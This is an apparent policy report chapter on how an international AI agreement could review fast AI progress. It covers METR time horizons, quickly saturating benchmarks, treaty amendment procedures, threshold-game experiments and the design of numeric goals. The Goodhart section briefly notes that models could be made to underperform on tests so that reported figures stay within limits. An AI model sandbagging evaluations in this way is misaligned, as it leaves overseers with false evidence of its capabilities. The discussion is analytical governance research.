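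Time horizons are also an uneven measure of capability, so a model with a horizon 33,000 times as long is not necessarily 33,000 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

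Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

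### Tests that expire within a cycle

To measure five years of AI progress, reviewers would need a test that stayed useful for five years. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026 to 62.7% on the standard software in early September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that even a perfect score on such closed puzzles would not show that a model can cope with the real world.

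METR's own tasks became inadequate faster. In January 2026 it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, on 8 May, it added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's researchers added much longer tasks in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

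Each replacement also makes results harder to compare over time. The January changes cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A stocktake in 2031 could run the same test on models from 2026 and 2031 only if developers had kept the older ones available, so an AI agreement would need to require this from the start.

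### Evidence of slower change

AI progress looks slower on real work than on tasks designed as tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the forecasts imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

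OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

A METR-style curve fitted to those four percentages gives a rough idea of the pace. On that curve, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises from 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it every 19 months. The 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but Naam's adjusted estimate for October is also 16 minutes. On METR's tests, by contrast, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

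The rate of AI progress that matters for a review depends on the danger. Criminals who can repeat an attack until it works may need only a model that succeeds half the time, whereas a company that wants to hand its research over to AI needs a reliable one. A constant 33-fold gap between tests and real work is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, that gap would delay real-world capability by only 20 months, a third of a stocktake cycle. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and if he is right, the delay will be longer.

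Judgement is another weak point for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful.

Businesses have also adopted AI more slowly than developers have improved it. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025, doubling roughly every 16 months. The Bureau has since widened its survey question, so later figures are not comparable. A five-yearly review might be adequate for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes in employment, but a single company could cause a catastrophe with a model that no other firm had adopted.

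Some forecasters expect AI progress to slow because developers have recently scaled up reinforcement learning from a very low base. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. The argument is plausible, but forecasts of slower progress have a poor recent record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making predictions for the year, the researcher thought they were much too conservative, and by November the estimate was about a working week.

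Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out*, 2026). The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending. Governments must choose a review schedule before they can know which explanation is right, so they need one that works at either speed.

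### Faster procedures and their records

Bengio's team found that one AI safety report a year was not enough. Between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions, they published two shorter updates, one in October 2025 on capabilities and one in November on safeguards. The updates were quick because they didn't need government approval, but governments also didn't have to respond to them.

Governments have sometimes changed binding limits almost as quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after the UN notifies them, without ratification. In 1987 the parties agreed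 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

The adjustment procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. When the parties decided in 2016 to control HFCs, which warm the climate, they needed an amendment. It took effect in 2019 and binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement with a compute cap could copy the procedure, because the cap would be a number that the parties could adjust.

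The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a quick procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, but a single country can slow it down. Countries must declare listed chemicals and accept inspections. In March 2018 attackers used an unlisted nerve agent, a Novichok, in the English city of Salisbury. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. The convention's executive council recommended the change, which would have been approved if no country had objected within 90 days. Russia objected, so the full conference had to decide. In November 2019 it adopted the proposal, along with a revised Russian one, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first changes to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. The delay mattered less because the convention had always banned the use of any toxic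 chemical as a weapon, listed or not.

The table compares these procedures with the pace of AI, assuming that time horizons double every four months.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Claude Opus 5.5 for testing before release | 10 working days | 1.1 times |
| UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack | About 2 months | 1.4 times |
| METR's review inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
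| Stricter CFC limits, from decision in 1990 to legal force | 8 months | 4 times |
| Climate stocktake | 2 years | 64 times |
| Novichok listing, from attack to legal force | 27 months | 110 times |
| International standard on AI risk management | 4 to 5 years | 4,000 to 33,000 times |

The last row comes from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), in which Chris Meserole, who heads an association of AI developers, says the standard took far too long.

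### Reviews that start when something happens

Governments could also hold a review after any significant event or test result. By September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they had negotiated a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety did not hold an extraordinary meeting until August 2012. The speed of such a review therefore depends on the procedure that follows the trigger, and a review triggered by an accident cannot prevent the harm that accident has already caused.

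A test result could give earlier warning, but someone has to declare that a model has crossed the line, and in Anthropic's case no outsider had that job. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its AI research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read METR's report on the company and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Six weeks before the report, METR (2026) had assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate the company's research, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

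The choice of measure matters as much as the level. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which reflects only the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a perplexity trigger would not have gone off while models learned to reason at length. Time horizons would have picked up that progress, but if they double every four months, an error of 2.3 times in their level would set off a trigger about five months early or late. An early alarm would be tolerable if it only convened a meeting, but much less so if it halted training.

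AI progress could also determine when reviews take place. If governments met each time the longest measured horizon had grown tenfold, they would meet about every 13 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and about every 23 months if it doubled every seven. They would still need a fixed date as a backstop, because a test that stopped registering progress would never trigger a meeting.

### What has to be fast

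Keeping pace with AI requires getting facts quickly, and evaluators can already supply them. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, but securing access takes longer. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators get access only at a company's discretion. OpenAI thinks AI companies should be required to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and it released two such reports between September and November. A legal requirement to do this could take years to negotiate, but it would then produce new figures every few months without further negotiation.

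Emergency steps also have to be fast, and they are easier to accept if they expire. When the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency, its director-general can issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar rule for emergency changes to its compute thresholds.

The goal can stay the same for decades. The Paris temperature limits have not changed since 2015, although scientists revise the remaining carbon budget every year, and the ban on chemical weapons did not need rewriting when a new poison appeared. An agreement to prevent AI from killing large numbers of people would also last. Its thresholds, lists of dangerous abilities and test methods would become outdated, so the treaty should keep them in an annex that governments can change without ratification.

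### What frequent reviews cost small states

Every additional review needs people to prepare for it. The United Nations says six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the first UN Dialogue on AI. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, and Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, says the discussions are held disproportionately in Geneva. A government with one AI official could probably attend an annual meeting but not also answer a quarterly questionnaire.

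Procedures that treat silence as consent are especially risky for such governments. Under a 90-day rule like the one for chemical weapons, a ministry without a specialist might accept a change it had not understood. Longer notice would help but would slow the procedure. A regional office advising several governments at once would help without the delay.

Slow reviews can hurt small states too. Governments have argued for years over whether the IPCC should finish its next assessment in time for the 2028 stocktake. India and Saudi Arabia were among those that resisted a faster schedule, saying it would leave scientists from developing countries too little time to contribute. Many small island states wanted the faster schedule because they have the most to lose if the stocktake relies on old science.

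An AI agreement could reduce this conflict by requiring the governments that hold the information to do most of the reporting. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement already lets the least developed countries and small island states report at their own discretion. Similar discretion would leave smaller gaps in AI reporting than in climate reporting, because only a few countries have companies that build frontier models.

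## Whether a numeric goal would help or distort AI governance

Governments could hold quick reviews, excuse small states from most of the reporting and keep technical thresholds in an annex without setting a numeric collective goal. They worked on climate without one from 1992 until they adopted 2 °C in 2010. Whether they should do the same for AI depends on how people behave once they have a number, and there is some evidence about that.

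### The case for a number

A numeric goal gives parties something to settle on, which is how the Jaegers explained the appeal of 2 °C. It also makes a shortfall visible, as it did in Dubai, and makes weakening hard to hide. If a treaty's limit on training runs rose from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP between drafts, the tenfold increase would be plain, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether replacing "severe" harm with "catastrophic" harm had changed anything. Researchers could tell that OpenAI had dropped its test of doubled productivity in cyberattacks because the draft framework had contained a figure.

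Critics often object that there is no natural place to draw a line for AI. A campaigner for the Global Call for AI Red Lines replied that regulators of aircraft and reactors had no natural line either. Those regulators accept about a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year for each plane or plant. The campaigner argued that they could have picked a figure ten times higher or lower, and that what matters is that they picked one.

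The comparison is roughly right. The American limit for reactor core damage is one in 10,000 a year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the goal of one accident in 10 million flight hours has about a one in 3,300 chance of an accident each year. Experts also had reasons for choosing such levels. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at the level of everyday risks, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

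An AI limit could therefore be somewhat arbitrary and still useful, provided assessors had a scale for measuring the risk, as nuclear and aviation engineers do.

### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

The best evidence on whether a known limit helps people cooperate comes from games played for money. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), 300 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each group member then received €0.05 for every chip in the pool. The instructions did not mention climate.

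In the simplest version, groups bought 49 chips on average. In another, every player would lose €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Groups averaged 151, and eight out of ten avoided the loss. In the last, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. Groups averaged 77 chips. Nine out of ten were certain to lose the money, and the tenth had cut its risk by only 7%.

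Players who knew that a threshold existed, but not exactly where, bought over 50% more chips than players who faced none. The extra chips helped them little, because a pool of 77 chips was too small to reach even the lowest possible threshold.

In a companion paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range to find out how much uncertainty players could tolerate. Suppose the possible thresholds span R chips and the pool is already within that span. One more €1 chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R and pays €0.05, so it is worth buying for oneself if

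15 ÷ R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which holds when R is below about 15.8. The theory, which Barrett had worked out earlier, predicts that groups can cooperate on one side of that line and will fail on the other.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Result for ten groups | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
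| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 certain to avoid it, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none avoided it | 18% |

Groups mostly succeeded when the range was five chips either side of 150 and failed completely when it was ten. With the wider range, another chip was worth €8 to the ten players together but only €0.80 to the player who paid €1 for it. The top and bottom rows match the results in the other 2014 paper exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

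### Whether the result carries over to AI

Uncertainty about AI is far wider than in any of these games. Proposals to ban large training runs set the threshold anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and none of their supporters claims to know where catastrophe begins. The narrowest published guess may be Pachocki's perplexity range of 0.68 to 0.70, but it concerns when new abilities will appear, not catastrophe.

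A larger loss, by contrast, lets players tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold. If they had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been 158 chips wide, and the range from 100 to 200 would have fallen within it. An AI catastrophe would hurt a country far more than losing €150 would hurt a student, so a government that believed in the danger might hold back even without knowing where the threshold was. But the calculation uses the loss a government expects. A government that thinks a catastrophe is a tenth as likely as another does will tolerate a tenth as much uncertainty, so the governments most sceptical of the danger would be the first to defect.

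A negotiated number would also differ from the game's 150-chip threshold, which was real. Governments could agree to treat 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for catastrophe, but nobody would expect it to be exactly there, so the fear that made the groups cooperate would be missing. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that parties need enforcement where a threshold is very uncertain, and they cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. The nearest AI equivalent would be to withhold advanced AI chips from countries that broke the limit.

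Another difference is that the group could make up for one stingy member, while one AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful. But only a few countries have companies at the frontier, and free riding is generally easier to prevent in a small group.

### What grading did to promises

Another experiment, reported in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), tested pledge and review itself. The 195 students played in groups of five, and each group could buy up to 100 chips, a quarter of them cheap. Every player would lose €20 if the group bought 50 or fewer, and each chip above 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points. Players proposed a group target, and the median became the target. Then they announced individual pledges and bought chips in two rounds.

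In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of buying, or at the end. The only penalty for a bad grade was embarrassment.

In every version, groups pledged less than their target and bought less than they pledged. Groups with grading set higher targets and pledged more, though the evidence for some of these differences was weak. Their purchases rose much less. Grading at the end worked best, with purchases 19% higher than without grading and the average risk of the loss down from 84% to 62%. Even that difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance, with ten groups in each condition.

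Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 bought 70 chips on average, and the others bought 59. The ambitious target may have encouraged them to buy more, or cooperative people may be more likely to choose ambitious targets. The presence of free riders mattered more. The six groups that bought 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 players, out of five, who bought five or fewer in the first round. Only one of the 11 groups that bought at least 75 had such a player.

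When players graded one another between rounds, they soon stopped giving credit for pledges and based the grades on what each player had bought. At the end, among players who had bought the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. AI reviewers should probably expect to stop giving credit for promises too, and plan to spend their time on what companies have done since the last review.

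These students had perfect information about each other. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that climate pledges are hard to compare because they come in different forms, and that polluting industries can move to countries that do not cut emissions. AI has a similar problem, since a company that slows down may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. The experiment therefore probably overstates what review alone could achieve, although it found no sign that review does harm.

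### How a number can mislead

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The short version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Margaret Thatcher's government set targets for money growth in 1980 and repeatedly overshot them while inflation fell, so money growth turned out to be a poor guide to inflation.

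The same thing could happen with almost any of the proposed AI limits. Developers could move work from training to inference or make models underperform on tests, and the reported figure would stay within the limit while the danger grew. Average temperature is harder to manipulate because no country controls the world's thermometers, but governments could still meet the temperature target by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while CO2 kept rising and the oceans kept acidifying.

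The best defence against Goodhart's problem, in which a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, is to judge parties on a figure they neither produce nor control. Independent evaluators with private tests could partly do this for AI. But the problem is mildest when the figure is a worldwide total that no single party can change much, and AI has no such total.

A limit can also encourage people to do no more than it requires. The groups that faced a threshold of exactly 150 chips bought 151 on average. Stopping there made sense, because each further chip cost €1 and returned only €0.50 to the group. An AI developer at the limit could not know that the danger ended there. An AI agreement could guard against developers stopping at the limit by copying the British nuclear rule that operators must keep reducing risk below it. Even a bad limit would allow a developer less than having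 no limit.

False precision is easier to avoid, because estimates can be given in bands. Engineers rate safety equipment, such as an emergency shut-off, in four bands called Safety Integrity Levels. Equipment in the lowest band fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and equipment in the highest fails between 0.001% and 0.01%. Each band spans a factor of ten, so engineers don't have to defend an exact figure. Similar bands would keep AI estimates from looking more precise than they are, but forecasters would still disagree. The median specialist's 3% and the median superforecaster's 0.38% would fall into different bands.

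### Who sets the threshold

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that because governments have never agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, AI companies and safety organisations have decided for them. They say these groups justify accepting more danger by citing a race with China and speculative risks of extinction.

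They build on Starr's distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Engineers estimate the risk, and in a democracy elected representatives and regulators decide whether to accept it, drawing on public attitudes. Starr thought that experts doing both was a sign of an autocratic society.

Khlaaf and Myers West find that companies' own frameworks mix setting a risk limit with judging whether a system meets it. Traditionally, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit derived separately, from an analysis of what society will tolerate. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set the limit. A company that does this both chooses the limit and judges whether it has met it.

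Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism also applies to AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% existential risk per month, which assumes that the United States must stay ahead of China. AI Futures Project is not an AI company and wants the government to enforce the limit, so this is hardly industry capture. But they object to limits based on an AI race, and the public might well choose a much lower limit if asked directly.

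Their paper is weaker on extinction, which they treat as speculative without showing that it is unlikely. They also believe that safety can be judged only for a particular use in a particular setting. Their argument therefore supports publicly chosen thresholds for specific uses, such as software that helps soldiers select targets, but not a single global threshold for AI as a whole.

Stating the goal in words instead of numbers would not prevent capture. Companies already choose what counts as "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker, and outsiders find these terms harder to contest than a number. A better protection is to separate Starr's two jobs by having outside experts produce the estimate and governments choose the limit after public hearings.

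A single number would also draw attention away from whatever it left out. If reviewers measured only the chance of mass death, governments could report success while AI systems misidentified targets, or while attackers tampered with the commercial models that armed forces had adopted. Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of extinction already has this effect. One response is that a treaty can have a narrow purpose. Ignoring most other pollution did not make the Montreal Protocol a failure. The opposite response is to set goals for many problems at once, as the UN did in 2015 with the Sustainable Development Goals.

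### What the development goals changed

In 2022, the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues published an assessment of whether the Sustainable Development Goals had changed politics. The team of 61 scholars drew on more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had mostly changed how people talked, rather than laws, policies or institutions. By then 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress, but there was little evidence that governments had moved substantial money to meet the goals.

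Governments tended to carry out the UN goals that matched their existing plans. Paraguay, for example, adopted its national plan for 2030 a year before the UN adopted the goals, and never merged the two. Campaign groups did use the goals to hold governments to account, and cities were often more ambitious than their national governments.

The assessment is limited because the team relied mainly on English-language journal articles, ended their search in April 2021, and had to trust each study's judgement about whether the goals had caused a change. But later work by members of the same research community largely supports its findings. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?*, the final report of an EU-funded project that ran to the end of 2024, found that many international organisations cite the goals to legitimise mandates they already had.

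Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026) take a slightly more favourable view in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, which introduces seven newer studies. They think the goals have begun to take root, unevenly, in national and local institutions, but they also describe the whole agenda as in serious crisis. All three worked on the 2022 assessment, so this is a modest change of mind among sceptics.

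Many of the 169 targets under the Sustainable Development Goals have numbers, so numbers alone do not make governments act. But the goals are a poor test of what a single number could do, because a government can always find some targets that suit it and none of them comes with a national share. When the IPCC reported on 1.5 °C, the British parliament had one figure to respond to, and it tightened its legal emissions target within a year. For AI, the goals offer a stronger lesson about long lists of indicators, which also let governments pick and choose.

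### Designs between no number and one number

Governments can choose a goal that falls between a vague aim and a single figure. The table gives an AI version of four such designs.

| Design | What an AI agreement might contain | What reviewers could report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in words, with measured limits beneath it | "No AI system may put mass death within reach of a small group", plus limits on compute and on named abilities | Which limits developers have broken |
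| Range | Training runs should stay between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP at most | Which runs exceeded the upper end, and which fell in between |
| Several indicators | Separate minimum standards for testing, safeguards and incident reporting | Which standards the world has missed |
| Provisional number | A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, with a date for revising it | Whether developers kept to it, and whether it still makes sense |

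A goal stated in words is the easiest to agree on. The red-lines campaigner recommends this design, with a technical body updating the detailed definitions outside the treaty. But governments might treat the limits as the goal. If developers met every limit and a model still gave a small group the means to kill millions, the agreement would have failed. The treaty should define such an outcome as a failure and require the parties to change the limits.

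A range reflects uncertainty better than a single number, but each party can quote the end it prefers. Parties did this with the Paris Agreement's two temperatures until the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary goal. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, groups facing a range of 145 to 155 chips often aimed for the safe end, while those facing wider ranges gave up. A range for AI that spans a factor of 100 would probably be too wide to restrain anyone.

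Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, because a developer would have to distort all of them. They can also cover harms that a single figure would omit. To avoid arguing over weights, reviewers could judge the whole by the worst result, as European water law requires for the ecological status of rivers. This strict rule would produce false alarms. If each of ten indicators wrongly signals failure 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one will do so in about 40% of reviews. Reviewers would need to recheck a failing indicator before announcing that the world had missed its goal.

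A provisional number would let governments begin before they know the right level. AI Futures Project recommends something similar for American regulation, starting with the simplest rule and replacing it with better ones. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers rather than to improve their models. Minimum shares of compute or limits on which models can do AI research would follow, and a risk threshold would come last because it needs the most preparation.

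Setting a date to revise the goal is as important as choosing the number. The review that governments promised at Cancún gave island states a chance to push for 1.5 °C, whereas the European Commission has no fixed date for updating its compute threshold.

Governments would also have to decide what happens if they miss their deadline for agreeing on a new number. If the old limit lapses, countries that dislike limits could end it by waiting. If it stays in force unchanged, it would permit more capable models every year as algorithms improve. The limit could instead fall automatically unless the parties vote otherwise, for example threefold each year, from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁵ after two years. Countries that wanted a looser limit would then have to argue for it in public.
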